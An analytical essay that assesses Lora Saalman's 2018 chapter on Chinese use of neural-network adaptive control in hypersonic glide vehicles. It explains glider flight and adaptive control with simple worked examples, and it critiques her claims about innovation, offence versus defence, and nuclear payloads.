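# Lora Saalman on China's Use of Neural Networks in Hypersonic Glide Vehicles

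## Hypersonic glide vehicles and Saalman's research before 2018

In December 2018 the American analyst Lora Saalman published a short chapter, "China's Integration of Neural Networks into Hypersonic Glide Vehicles", in *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order*, by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, a white paper of the US Defense Department's Strategic Multilayer Assessment. A hypersonic glide vehicle is an unpowered craft, lifted by a rocket, that glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. A neural network is a mathematical function whose weights engineers can adjust to approximate a relationship they do not know. Saalman concluded from more than 300 Chinese technical papers and articles that Chinese researchers were innovating quickly in combining the two, and had shifted their attention from countering other countries' weapons to developing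 China's own. She took this as a sign that China's official stance of "active defense" might be moving towards a stronger offence.

The white paper's editor, Nicholas Wright, built it around whether AI could let authoritarian states grow rich without giving up political control, by helping them monitor and control their citizens. It also considers how such regimes would compete with liberal democracies. Most of it has little to do with missiles. Saalman's chapter, the twenty-first of 27, is in a part on military matters, alongside chapters on hacking, escalation risks, AI in Chinese command decisions and Russian military AI. The Defense Department sponsored the volume, as the EastWest Institute noted in *Dr. Saalman Contributes to White Paper on AI in China* (2019), but the contributors' views are their own, not the US government's. The executive summary slightly overstates Saalman's findings.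 It lists three trends, including growing "domestic and international collaboration", while her abstract lists two and mentions only domestic collaboration.

Saalman works mainly from Chinese-language sources on nuclear, cyber and advanced conventional weapons. In 2018 she was at the EastWest Institute, a think tank where she became vice president for the Asia-Pacific. Before that she directed the China programme of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and earlier she taught at the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a Defense Department institute in Honolulu. She later returned to SIPRI, which lists her as an associate senior fellow.

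### How a glide vehicle flies

Hypersonic glide vehicles differ from ballistic warheads more in their flight path than in their speed. The South China Morning Post has pointed out that the payloads of the first intercontinental missiles, the American Atlas and the Soviet R-7, already re-entered the atmosphere at well over Mach 5, five times the speed of sound. A rocket carries a ballistic warhead high above the atmosphere, and the warhead then follows an arc under gravity that a defender can calculate from early observations. A glide vehicle also starts on a rocket, but on a flatter course that re-enters the atmosphere early or never leaves it. Bhalla (2017), in *Hypersonic Technology and Weapons*, puts the point of release at about 100 km. The vehicle then glides through near space, the layer between ordinary flight altitudes and orbit, roughly 20 to 100 km up, where the thin air gives it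 lift and allows it to steer.

The physicist James Acton (2017) placed glide vehicles at one end of a spectrum and terminally guided ballistic missiles at the other in *China's Advanced Weapons*, his February testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Terminally guided missiles, such as China's anti-ship DF-21D, follow a ballistic arc until re-entry and then steer with fins. Designs that generate more lift relative to drag glide farther and sit closer to the glide-vehicle end. Acton thought it possible, though by no means certain, that China's glider was an improved version of a re-entry vehicle it already had.

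A glider is harder for missile defences to track for two reasons. It can turn, so a defender cannot predict its point of impact by extending its course. It also flies low, and the curve of the Earth hides low objects from distant radars. Without accounting for refraction, a radar at sea level can detect an object 1,000 km up from about 3,700 km away, but an object 50 km up from only about 800 km. Satellites with infrared sensors can detect the launch, but Acton wrote that it was uncertain whether they could keep tracking the glider by the heat it produces as it moves through the air.

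How much this helps an attacker depends on the defence. Saalman (2017), in *Factoring Russia into the US–Chinese Equation on Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, called gliders "almost impossible to intercept" with conventional tracking systems. Acton more carefully distinguished between area and point defences. Area defences, like the US interceptors in Alaska and California, protect a large territory by hitting warheads early, while they pass through outer space. Gliders would probably be very good at defeating these. Point defences, like the Patriot missile, protect a single target or a small cluster and shoot at the last moment. By then air resistance has slowed the glider considerably, so it would probably do somewhat worse against them than the ballistic missiles China already had.

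The payload therefore matters. Acton reasoned that a Chinese glider with a nuclear warhead and intercontinental range would mostly preserve the existing balance, because it would restore China's ability to retaliate through American defences. One with a conventional warhead and the same range would be a new kind of threat to the continental United States. The two also need different engineering, because a conventional warhead has to land within a few metres of its target, while a nuclear one can be ten or even a hundred times less accurate. The US Air Force's intelligence centre for foreign weapons associated the Chinese programme with nuclear forces, but Acton could not determine the intended payload from public evidence. He also acknowledged that Beijing might have no firm purpose, since it has previously started advanced weapons programmes for fear of a technology gap and does not always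 deploy the resulting weapons.

### Prompt global strike and active defense

Much of the Chinese interest in gliders began as worry about prompt global strike, the name for US plans for non-nuclear weapons that can hit distant targets quickly. Introducing Saalman's talk *China's Views on Prompt Global Strike* (2013), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the goal was to hit any target in the world within one hour. It added that Washington had repeatedly described the weapons as a niche capability, but that Beijing did not fully trust this assurance.

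The programme changed several times. Saalman recounted in *Prompt Global Strike* (2014) that the Bush administration first considered putting conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles. An adversary could have mistaken such a launch for a nuclear one, and research shifted to gliders. None of the technology then receiving substantial funding would have met the one-hour goal.

Chinese strategists feared the weapons in combination with missile defence. They called the pair spear and shield, the two characters that make up the Chinese word for "contradiction". The weapons could destroy China's missiles and command centres before they were used, and missile defence could then stop whatever China launched in reply. The strategists were more worried because the weapons carried no nuclear warhead, which would make a president less hesitant to use them. China has pledged never to use nuclear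 weapons first, so it would also have to decide whether a conventional strike on its nuclear forces released it from that pledge. Many of the strategists doubted that China's early-warning systems would detect the attack in time.

Some of this fear was exaggerated. Chinese writers counted systems as prompt global strike that Washington did not, including the X-37B, a reusable unmanned space plane. They also counted programmes cancelled years before, because they believed that no American weapons project ever truly ends. Saalman noted that the articles often overestimated how far the US systems had come. The error hardly mattered for her purposes, since China could be expected to arm against the threat it perceived.

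China's declared response to threats is active defense. *China's Military Strategy* (2015), in the text published by Xinhua, calls it the essence of the Communist Party's military thought. The concept combines "the unity of strategic defense and operational and tactical offense" with a commitment to strike only after the enemy has struck: "We will not attack unless we are attacked". It therefore limits when China may go to war, but allows offensive operations and tactics, and weapons built for them, once a war has begun. A Chinese missile designed to penetrate defenses is compatible with active defense if China intends to fire it only after being attacked, though that intention is harder to discern from technical journals than the missile itself.

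### Saalman's findings from 2014 to 2017

Saalman read those journals because China's official defence papers were getting shorter, she argued in 2014, while the technical literature was growing and had begun to discuss strategy alongside engineering. She found more than 4,000 Chinese studies on boost-glide technology, more than 7,000 on hypersonics and nearly 27,000 on precision guidance. From these she took a cross-section of 1,000, covering every article that mentioned prompt global strike, and a random selection of 358 on hypersonic and precision technology.

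In this sample, Saalman saw China studying American weapons as both a threat and a model. Chinese institutes were developing their own gliders while looking for countermeasures such as better infrared detection, lasers, and interference with the satellite links that US weapons would depend on. More than a third of the studies discussed "optimizing" capabilities associated with the US systems, and nearly half covered long-range systems and related subjects such as near space and re-entry. China had flown its first known glider test on 9 January 2014, three months before the paper came out. Saalman thought the craft, which US officials called the WU-14, could stabilize relations with Washington by making China's nuclear deterrent harder to defeat. She thought it could also destabilize them if Chinese planners applied to their own weapon the pre-emptive logic they saw in the American one.

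In her 2014 paper, Saalman already described "China's shift from defensive countermeasures to offensive capabilities" and a stronger offensive component in active defense. She also reported closer cooperation among Chinese institutes and a turn from copying towards innovation. All of these ideas return in her 2018 chapter. Because the literature she described in 2014 already mixed defensive and offensive elements, any change she reported in 2018 has to be one of degree or pace.

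In 2014 Saalman wrote that the glider could give China global range if mounted on an intercontinental missile, an estimate that now looks generous. Acton, who worked from the airspace closures that China announced before its tests, counted seven flights of 1,250 to 2,100 km between January 2014 and April 2016. The last two were the shortest, and at least one, in August 2014, had probably failed. He argued that a glider built for the speed of a medium-range missile would almost certainly be destroyed at intercontinental speed, and that a longer-range one would need new aerodynamics, better heat protection and a control system that could handle harder flight conditions.

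By January 2017 Saalman had a new collection of 1,675 Chinese-language texts on gliders, and her paper of that month examined the 872, or 52 per cent, that mentioned Russia. She objected that Western analysts treated the subject as a contest between two countries, when Chinese researchers were also following Russia's tests and both governments feared US missile defence. Russia had reportedly tested its glider on an intercontinental missile and wanted it to defeat US defences, which suggested a nuclear warhead. China was hedging between a conventional and a nuclear payload. Discussion of mounting its glider, by then known as the DF-ZF, on the medium-range DF-21 and intermediate-range DF-26 missiles suggested a conventional weapon for a regional war. But roughly a quarter of the Chinese technical studies focused on US missile defences, and Saalman inferred that China might follow Russia towards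 a nuclear payload.

Saalman saw danger whether China armed its gliders with conventional or nuclear warheads. A conventional glider in a regional war would be a weapon for early use, perhaps before the other side had fired. If China then put nuclear warheads on weapons its planners already regarded as usable, the taboo on nuclear use might weaken. The inference is reasonable, but the counts behind it are thin. One of her two main figures covers only a quarter of the studies. The other, that about half the studies dealt with "countering or developing" longer-range systems, combines defensive and offensive work, so it cannot show which was growing.

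Saalman's second SIPRI piece of 2017, on China's calculus, was her half of a chapter written with the Chinese nuclear expert Zhao Tong (Zhao and Saalman, *Calculus on Missile Defence and Hypersonic Glide*). It condenses her January paper and draws on the same 872 texts. In January she had written that a turn to nuclear-armed gliders could alter China's policy of no first use. In the version on SIPRI's website, she makes the weaker claim that it could alter how experts interpret that policy. In both versions, she grants that if "rapid response", a phrase common in the Chinese texts, means retaliation, then gliders could fit within active defense and make a Chinese first strike less likely.

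Both also say that most of the Chinese papers on manoeuvrability, re-entry and range mirrored American advances. Acton highlighted this finding in his testimony to the commission in February 2017, saying Saalman had found that the unclassified Chinese literature on gliders "draws very heavily from the unclassified American literature on the same subject". He had little doubt that Chinese scientists followed US work closely and might be trying to copy it, but he had no evidence either way on whether they also used stolen secrets.

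Acton saw this as a reason for caution in using the literature as evidence. He believed that in a number of cases, Chinese researchers or journalists who knew effectively nothing about their own country's programme had copied descriptions of American ones, which the US press then reported as facts about China. *Aviation Week* had illustrated the January 2014 test with a picture of a glider from a Chinese engineering article, but a Google search showed that the glider was the US Army's Advanced Hypersonic Weapon. Saalman wrote in 2018 that Chinese researchers were increasingly building on one another's work. This was a change from only a year or two earlier, when the literature had taken much of its material from the United States.

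## What the 2018 chapter reported about neural networks in flight control

Saalman's chapter in Ahmed and colleagues has four pages of text and four of references. It draws on about 300 papers and articles, which build on her collection of 2,000 works on hypersonics and 1,000 on AI. Many of the authors she names work at military universities, including the National University of Defense Technology and the engineering universities of the Rocket Force and the Air Force. Others work at universities such as Tsinghua, Beihang and Tianjin, or in state industry, notably the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which builds rockets and missiles. Saalman does not say how she selected the 300 or how many concern neural networks.

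Saalman's section "Innovative and Prolific Research" presents her technical findings on methods for keeping a glider stable and under control. Whether these methods were new depends on what they do, which is easier to see on a simpler machine.

### The control problem

A flight controller measures how far a vehicle's attitude, the direction in which it points, is from the intended one, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. In the simplest design, engineers fix in advance how strongly the controller reacts. Saalman writes that such fixed parameters would not work for a glider re-entering the atmosphere at great speed and in intense heat. The vehicle's response is nonlinear, so doubling the deflection of a control surface does not double the turn. The response also changes quickly as the glider slows and descends into denser air, and engineers know the aerodynamic forces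 only roughly beforehand. In the revised chapter, published in SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), she added strong coupling to these difficulties, meaning that a command to roll the vehicle may also make it pitch or yaw.

Aircraft designers faced a milder version of this problem in the 1950s. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021), adaptive control began with autopilots for high-performance aircraft, which flew in such varied conditions that constant settings might have limited them to a small part of their range. By 1957, two engineers, Drenick and Shahbender, had defined an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Researchers later adopted neural networks as a flexible way to represent whatever the designer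 does not know. Annaswamy and Fradkov place the first large wave of that work in the 1990s.

### Adaptive control of an electric motor

Suppose a motor turns a shaft at speed x. In convenient units, the speed changes according to

dx/dt = u − f(x)

where u is the drive that the controller applies and f(x) is the friction, which nobody has measured. The controller sets

u = f̂ − k(x − target)

where f̂ is its estimate of the friction and k, the gain, determines how strongly it reacts to an error in speed. The first term cancels the friction and the second corrects what is left.

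Suppose the true friction is 3, the estimate is 2 and the gain is 2. At the target speed the controller supplies a drive of 2 against a friction of 3, so the shaft slows until it is 0.5 below the target. At that speed the second term adds 2 × 0.5 = 1, which brings the drive up to 3. The motor will run 0.5 too slowly for as long as the estimate stays at 2. Doubling the gain would only halve the shortfall, and a high gain also magnifies every error in the speed sensor.

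An adaptive controller corrects the estimate instead. It raises f̂ while the motor runs too slowly and lowers it while the motor runs too fast:

df̂/dt = −γ(x − target)

where γ sets the pace of learning. If the estimate rises to 2.5, the speed settles only 0.25 below the target, and at 3 the error vanishes.

A single number is enough if the friction is constant. Real friction varies with speed, so the designer replaces the number with a neural network that estimates friction from speed. The error in speed now adjusts the network's weights. Many of these controllers use a radial basis function network, which adds up bell-shaped curves, each centred on one operating condition. The controller can therefore correct the estimate at one speed while barely changing the estimates for very different speeds. Saalman says that a number of the Chinese papers use such networks to cope with uncertain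 aerodynamic parameters.

The network learns only about the conditions it encounters. Running a motor at one speed provides no data about friction at other speeds, so the controller can track its target perfectly while most of its friction estimate is still wrong. A controller has to probe a system to learn about it, but it also has to be cautious to keep the system stable, and too much of either interferes with the other. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum described this dilemma in 1960 and called it dual control. A glider has little opportunity to probe because its only flight is short.

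### Why the proofs matter

Learning during operation adds a risk, because a bad adjustment can make the next error larger. The best-known early learning rule, which researchers at MIT proposed in 1958, moved each parameter in whichever direction reduced the error. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that this rule could make a system unstable, especially when there was a delay between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. The solution came from a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, in which the designer looks for a quantity, similar to energy, that is zero only when everything is as it should be, and then proves that it can never increase.

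For the motor with constant friction f, a suitable quantity is

V = ½(x − target)² + (f̂ − f)²/2γ

which combines the error in speed with the error in the estimate. Under the learning rule above, V changes at the rate −k(x − target)². This is never positive, so the two errors together can never grow beyond where they started. The proof depends on the form of the learning rule: the terms that contain both errors cancel exactly. Engineers therefore often work in the other direction, choosing V first and deriving the learning rule from it.

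In the early 1980s researchers found that even these rules could fail when outside disturbances acted on the machine, or when the designer's equations left out part of its behaviour. Much of the later work went into making adaptive controllers robust, which in this field means able to tolerate such disturbances and omissions. Saalman uses the word in this sense when she writes of "robust nonlinear adaptive control systems".

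The other techniques she mentions do different jobs, and a designer can combine several of them:

- In sliding mode control, the designer picks a relationship between the errors that would bring them to zero if it held, and the controller pushes the system firmly back whenever it departs from that relationship.
- Backstepping divides a system into a chain and designs the controller one link at a time. For a motor that has to stop at a certain angle, the engineer first works out the speed that would bring it there and then the drive that would produce that speed.
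- A bee colony algorithm is a search procedure, loosely modelled on foraging, that tries many candidate solutions, concentrates on the promising ones and abandons those that stop improving. The paper Saalman cites uses it to estimate unknown parameters.
- Cooperative formation control lets several vehicles exchange information and adjust their motion so that they keep a chosen arrangement.

Only some of this is machine learning. Sliding mode control and backstepping work without a neural network, though designers often add one to estimate the part of the system they cannot model.

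### What the network decides

In the motor example, the target speed is set outside the network. The network estimates friction and so changes the drive, but the equations give it no way to change that speed or control whether the motor runs. A neural network in a flight controller has the same role. It corrects a control signal so that the vehicle follows the motion it has been given, and does not select a target or decide to attack.

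Saalman goes much further, writing that neural networks are enhancing China's "communication and decision-making systems", its targeting, and its cyber and electronic warfare. Her footnote cites only a 2017 paper by Zhao Hewei and three colleagues at the Naval Aeronautical and Astronautical University, whose title describes the design of an adaptive neural network controller. Such a controller may well make a weapon more accurate, but the paper is weak evidence about command decisions or electronic warfare. In the SIPRI version, the networks are only "contributing to" these fields and "decision-support" replaces "decision-making", but Zhao's paper is still the only source.

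Recognising targets is a different task for neural networks, and a network built for it usually learns from many examples before anyone uses it. Nicholas Wright, introducing the white paper by Ahmed and colleagues, dates the recent leap in AI to around 2012 and finds the greatest progress in perception, such as recognising images and speech. Adaptive flight control comes from an older line of engineering. Recognition networks and adaptive controllers also fail differently. Herbert Lin warns in the same volume that people can easily use a machine-learning system outside the range of its training data without being alerted. An adaptive controller keeps learning in new conditions, but it is proven stable only if disturbances stay within the limits its designers assumed.

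### Testing the claim of innovation

Saalman compares Chinese progress with foreign studies of the 1990s, but the only one she cites is Willard Webster's "Artificial Neural Networks and Their Application to Weapons" (*Naval Engineers Journal*, May 1991). She lists uses from this literature, including missile seekers, sonar, automatic target recognition and autopilots, and quotes the verdict that neural networks were "high risk-high payoff". In her view, Chinese experts had "advanced beyond these foreign works" and were pursuing the payoff.

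Webster's article was 27 years old, so it is a weak standard for comparison. In the year it appeared, a NATO lecture series by Krogmann, Simpson and colleagues already covered neural networks for target recognition, military robots, and guidance and control. In September 2003 NASA (2003) announced that it had completed a series of evaluation flights on a modified F-15B fighter with "self-learning" neural network software. The finished system was to compare the aircraft's behaviour with a record of its normal behaviour and adjust the controls if damage or a failure had changed it. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe a later test in which the aircraft flew in formation while its software simulated a frozen stabilator, a movable tail surface. The engineers compared its handling with and without the neural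 network. Saalman reports no such flight by a Chinese glider. China might well keep one secret, so its absence from journals proves little, but the papers she cites cannot show that China had overtaken the American work.

Her account of the theory is even less convincing. She calls Lyapunov stability theory and the Singer model, a tool for tracking moving targets, "traditional foreign models", and says that Chinese researchers were developing their own models and algorithms beyond them. But Lyapunov's theory is the standard way to prove that adaptive controllers are stable, and a new algorithm does not supersede it. If "beyond" means only "in addition to", her claim is defensible, but readers learn little from it about innovation.

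Engineers still rely on the theory. In *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026), the main example of a nonlinear model is a deep neural network whose weights all change during operation, under rules derived from a Lyapunov analysis. *VPD-Centric Cascading Control with Neural Network Optimization for Energy-Efficient Climate Management* (2026) applies the same kind of proof to a greenhouse, where a neural network helps control the dryness of the air. The quantity V again combines the tracking error with the error in the weights, and an extra term keeps the weights from drifting. The proof gives an upper limit on the error but does not show that it reaches zero. The limit is roughly the size of the disturbances divided by the gain, just as the motor's shortfall was 1 divided by 2.

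Several techniques that Saalman credits to Chinese researchers also have a long international history. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, backstepping and feedback linearization both produced major results in the 1990s. Feedback linearization is closely related to the "nonlinear dynamic inverse" control on Saalman's list. Adjusting parameters in flight, which she presents as a move beyond traditional methods, was the founding idea of adaptive control. Chinese researchers are more likely to have contributed by combining known methods and fitting them to a vehicle that is very difficult to control. That can be valuable engineering, and it may matter more to a weapons programme than a new theorem, but it is a more modest achievement than "developing their own models" suggests.

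The reference list looks more like a cross-section of Chinese research on hypersonic flight, some of it using neural networks, than a set of studies about neural networks. Only three of its 25 Chinese studies name neural networks in their titles: those by Ma Guangfu and colleagues, by Ma Yu and Cai Yuanli, and by Zhao and his colleagues. Seven titles, including two of these three, contain the word "adaptive". Others concern aerodynamic heating, the tracking of gliders or foreign weapons programmes. Titles are only a rough guide, since a paper may use a neural network without naming it in the title. For example, Saalman cites two works for radial basis function networks whose titles don't mention them. The list is also a small part of the 300 works she read.

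The list also cannot confirm the "exponential release" of papers that Saalman describes. Seventeen of the 25 studies are from 2017 or 2018, but she set out to survey recent work and gives no totals by year.

Her evidence of collaboration is better, and it does not depend on whether the methods were new. One survey of guidance methods had authors from the National University of Defense Technology, the Beijing Institute of Tracking and Telecommunications Technology and the Rocket Force's Equipment Academy. Tsinghua researchers wrote an aerodynamics paper with colleagues from the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology. For the SIPRI version, Saalman added a 2015 paper on neural control of a hypersonic vehicle with a faulty actuator, by four authors from a naval university, Zhejiang University and a state shipbuilding corporation. She also cited an international collaboration, a study of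 adaptive control by three researchers in Nanjing and a Chinese colleague at the University of Virginia. In the book edition of the white paper, *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2019), she connected the domestic cooperation with "military-civilian fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between the civilian economy and the armed forces.

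These papers are enough to refute the idea that Chinese institutes worked in isolation, which was one of Saalman's aims. They do not show that collaboration was growing, because she gives no earlier figure for comparison. Her statement that Chinese researchers were increasingly building on one another's work is weaker for the same reason. Its footnote names three researchers from the same Beijing university, who wrote one paper together on sliding mode control. She could have tested the claim directly by counting the Chinese and foreign works that her 300 papers cite, year by year.

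## Saalman's case for a shift from defence to offence, 2018 to 2019

In the second half of her chapter in Ahmed and colleagues, Saalman moves from how Chinese engineers control gliders to why China may want them. She writes that five to ten years earlier, Chinese publications were mostly about foreign programmes and how to counter them. By 2018, American and Russian programmes appeared mainly in lists, and Chinese authors were writing in detail about China's own vehicles. Of the hundreds of recent works she surveyed, only one technical study, by Ren Zhang and Yu Jianglong of Beihang University, was explicitly intended to improve China's ability to intercept gliders. Most of the others, she says, were about penetrating missile defences.

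From this she inferred that China's posture was moving towards offence ahead of its doctrine. China had last published a military strategy in 2015, and she thought technical journals often revealed programmes before official documents did. In the abstract and the last paragraph, she wrote that active defense "may be trending towards a stronger offense", but shortly before the conclusion she stated as fact that China's orientation was shifting.

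### Two samples that are hard to compare

Saalman gives no yearly totals and does not explain how she classified papers as offensive or defensive. For the earlier period she relies on her own 2014 study, which covered every article mentioning prompt global strike and so was bound to include many about foreign weapons and ways to counter them. If she found the 2018 papers by searching for neural networks and hypersonic vehicles, most would have been engineering papers on improving a vehicle's flight, whatever the year. Some of the contrast between the two periods may come from the search terms. To establish a trend, she would have had to run the same search for each year and classify the results by the same rules.

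An increase in papers on Chinese vehicles would not be surprising, because China had been testing gliders since 2014 and a country with a vehicle to test has more reason to study its control problems. But the increase would show that the programme was maturing, which is little evidence of when China intends to use the weapon.

Interest in foreign programmes also persisted. Saalman cites a 31-page review of foreign hypersonic technology in 2017, by Zhang Can and four colleagues in the journal *Tactical Missile Technology*, and a 2016 article on Russian gliders.

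Not every paper on hypersonic control concerns a weapon. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2019) conclude in *高超音速飞行器及其制导控制技术综述*, a review of hypersonic vehicles and their guidance and control, that the field has to serve both strike weapons and reusable transport to and from space. A returning spacecraft also has to stay stable while it slows down in thickening air. In the revised essay for SIPRI, Saalman cites a paper on controlling an "air-breathing" hypersonic vehicle, which has an engine, so it is not a glider. She acknowledges there that Chinese authors define these vehicles broadly, but does not say how many of her 300 works concern gliders in the narrow sense.

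### Defensive papers in her own references

To stop a glider, a defender has to detect it, track it, predict its path and guide an interceptor to it. Saalman's count of one seems to include only work that names the last step, but at least three other studies in her reference list concern the earlier steps.

Zhang Kai and Xiong Jiajun published a paper in 2018 on predicting the path of gliding "targets". Saalman places them at the "Air Force Prediction Institute" and cites them among researchers solving glider control problems. But *临近空间高超声速跳跃式滑翔目标跟踪模型* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), a paper on tracking gliders that skip along the atmosphere, gives Xiong's employer as 空军预警学院, the Air Force Early Warning Academy. His listed specialities are early-warning intelligence analysis and data fusion. The "Prediction Institute" is probably a mistranslation of the academy's name, and Zhang and Xiong's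 paper almost certainly belongs to research on warning and defence.

Saalman also cites Guo Xiangke and three colleagues for new methods of flight control, though the title of their paper describes a tracking algorithm. Her footnote places the three colleagues at the School of Air and Missile Defense of the Air Force Engineering University. That affiliation alone does not show that the work was defensive, since two other researchers from the university's air and missile defence college wrote about controlling a hypersonic vehicle. In this case, however, both the affiliation and the subject suggest defence.

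The third study, by Wei Xiqing and three colleagues at the Shanghai Electro-Mechanical Engineering Institute, uses the Singer model to track a hypersonic vehicle and predict its path. The model describes how an observer can expect a target to accelerate when the observer does not know its plans:

da/dt = −αa + w

where a is the target's acceleration in one direction, w is a random disturbance and 1/α is roughly how long a manoeuvre lasts. Suppose a radar crew finds a glider turning with an acceleration of 10 m/s², and manoeuvres typically last 20 seconds. The expected acceleration is then about 3.7 m/s² after 20 seconds and 0.5 m/s² after a minute. This does not mean that the crew expects the glider to straighten out. They know less and less about which way it will turn, and the possible turns to the left and right average out. Each new radar measurement lets them correct the estimate.

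The glider's own flight controller does not need such a guess, because it issues the commands. An attacker could use the model to test how well a new glider would evade a radar, so an offensive purpose is possible, but defence is the simpler explanation. Including the interception study from Beihang, four of the 25 Chinese studies in Saalman's list are defensive. "Only one" is therefore a misleading summary, although the list is too small and selective to give a proportion for all 300.

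Other defensive work was easy to find in open journals. *Trajectory prediction of hypersonic vehicle based on adaptive IMM* (Zhai, Lei and colleagues, 2016) came from the same School of Air and Missile Defense. In November 2018, a month before Saalman's chapter appeared, Cheng, Yan and Cheng of Northwestern Polytechnical University submitted *基于气动性能分析的高超声速滑翔飞行器轨迹估计* (2019), on estimating the motion of a glider similar to the American HTV-2. They called the estimation of such targets a long-standing focus of research. They modelled the glider's aerodynamic properties as a speed-dependent baseline plus random deviations, which somewhat improved their estimates of its acceleration in simulations.

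Defensive research may still have grown more slowly than research on Chinese vehicles. Secrecy adds to the doubt, because China could be hiding its best work on interception or attack, which a count of journal articles would not include.

Both sides of an interception can use neural networks, so the term "AI-enabled" does not show whether research serves offence or defence. Sun, Yang and Ma (2023), in *Trajectory prediction in pipeline form for intercepting hypersonic gliding vehicles*, used a network with a memory for sequences to help a defender anticipate a glider's path. Liang, Gao and Jing, in *Trajectory prediction algorithm based on maneuver analysis for hypersonic glide vehicles*, used a deep neural network for similar predictions and cited growing demand from defence.

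### The fear of missing an attack

Saalman attributes the shift to Chinese researchers and strategists, who tend to assume that China could neither see an attack coming nor retaliate against it. She refers readers to her April 2018 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Fear of False Negatives: AI and China's Nuclear Posture". In early warning, a false negative is a real attack that goes undetected.

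She returned to the argument in a second chapter of the SIPRI volume, on unmanned platforms, drawing on 904 Chinese technical and strategic writings. She found that Chinese analysts were much more concerned about a fast, stealthy strike that their systems would fail to identify, let alone counter, than about false positives. American analysts often worry about false positives, which could start a war by mistake.

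Much of the AI research in those writings had unthreatening uses, such as diagnosing faults, training crews and processing sensor data. Saalman thought some of it could be stabilizing, since China might feel less insecure if it trusted its warning systems and its ability to retaliate. But that insecurity could also encourage China to automate more of its command and control, and so make a false alarm more likely. Operators who set an alarm to react to weaker signals will miss fewer attacks but respond to more harmless events, and they can reduce both errors only with better sensors or analysis.

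Later evidence supports the difference in emphasis but shows that it is not absolute. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, found that Chinese military writers still prized a fast reaction, but also that researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy had published studies in 2019 and 2020 on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. In 2021 a writer in the military's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, cited nuclear false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation. By 2025, according to Jamestown, an American research foundation, Chinese experts were debating the vulnerabilities that AI could introduce when processing early-warning data.

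The weaker part of Saalman's explanation is her step from this fear to a more offensive posture. A glider cannot help China notice an attack. Planners who feared missing one would first want better sensors and tracking, which is the kind of defensive research she believed was giving way. Richter and Tom cite open Chinese papers from 2017 and 2018 in which researchers combined data from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles, with the help of AI. A fear of false negatives would be expected to lead to such research.

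The fear could also persuade China to launch sooner, or to build weapons that would still be useful after a successful attack. Launching sooner is dangerous, especially if the alarm is false, but building such weapons is ordinary preparation for retaliation.

### Penetration, retaliation and nuclear warheads

Saalman treats the goal of penetrating missile defences as a sign of offence, but any country that fires a missile wants it to get through, and the country that fires second needs this most. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its opponent can intercept 20. If the country fires first, 80 get through, and missiles that couldn't be intercepted would raise that number by a quarter, to 100. If it waits and loses 85 missiles to an attack, the opponent can intercept all 15 that remain, so the country could retaliate only if its missiles couldn't be intercepted.

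A conventional glider aimed at a well-defended base or ship is different because, as Saalman argued in 2017, it would be most useful early in a war. To tell the two purposes apart, an analyst would want to know the glider's warhead, accuracy, likely targets and launch orders. Research on flight control provides little information about these. Even good evidence of plans to strike bases or ships would not by itself contradict active defense.

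Saalman's prediction about the warhead was close to her 2017 inference. She still saw China as hedging, but wrote that the aim of defeating missile defences gave its gliders "a strong potential" to carry nuclear warheads in the future. She added that her recent conversations with Chinese generals ("generals and admirals" in her writing for SIPRI) had reinforced the point.

Her technical reason is good for only some defences. It fits the American area defences because, as Acton had argued, a nuclear glider that evaded them would restore China's ability to retaliate. But conventional missiles also have to get past the defences around a base or an aircraft carrier, so a wish to penetrate those is weak evidence of which warhead a glider would carry.

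The conversations are harder to assess because Saalman does not report how many officers she spoke to, what they said or whether they worked on the programme. Officers in such talks may have inside knowledge, but they may also want to send a message to the United States through an American analyst. Her account of the conversations is a reason to take the prediction seriously, but other researchers cannot check it.

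Saalman's prediction of a nuclear warhead is also in tension with her main thesis. As long as China keeps its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, a nuclear glider is a weapon of retaliation, so greater confidence that the warhead is nuclear makes the glider weaker evidence of an offensive turn. Her two conclusions support each other only if China is also abandoning that promise or preparing to launch on warning of an attack, and the papers on flight control are not evidence of either.

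### The 2019 essay

Saalman's revised essay became chapter 4 of the SIPRI volume, which she edited and which grew out of a September 2018 workshop in Beijing. She kept the argument about offence, including the claim that only one study dealt explicitly with interception, but made some of the wording more careful. The introduction refers to a possible shift to a more offence-oriented version of active defence, and she left out the sentence that called AI "clearly a core technological driver" of the strategic changes.

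The main addition is a section on deterrence, in which Saalman cites a 2018 paper by Fan Chenxiao and four colleagues on why China needed hypersonic vehicles in near space. They wanted to counter layered air and missile defences, especially those protecting valuable military targets such as aircraft carrier groups and strategic command centres. Unlike a paper on sliding mode control, this one discusses the weapon's purpose, so it is some of the best evidence in either version. But carriers are natural targets for a conventional weapon in a regional war, so the passage is stronger evidence that Chinese engineers had offensive operations in mind than it is for her prediction about nuclear warheads.

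Saalman concludes from the paper that Chinese gliders should not be seen as only short- or intermediate-range weapons. She also notes that over a third of the recent works in her survey concerned near-space vehicles. That figure does not indicate range, because near space is a band of altitude that a glider flies through whether it travels 1,500 km or 10,000 km.

She adds that some of the studies focused on "global approximation" (全局逼近) for nonlinear hypersonic vehicles, which she also takes as a sign of long range. Her source is a review of adaptive control by Zhen Ziyang and three colleagues. In adaptive control, a neural network's approximation of an unknown function is global when it holds for all the relevant operating conditions, rather than only near one of them. For the electric motor described earlier, a global approximation would estimate the friction at every speed.

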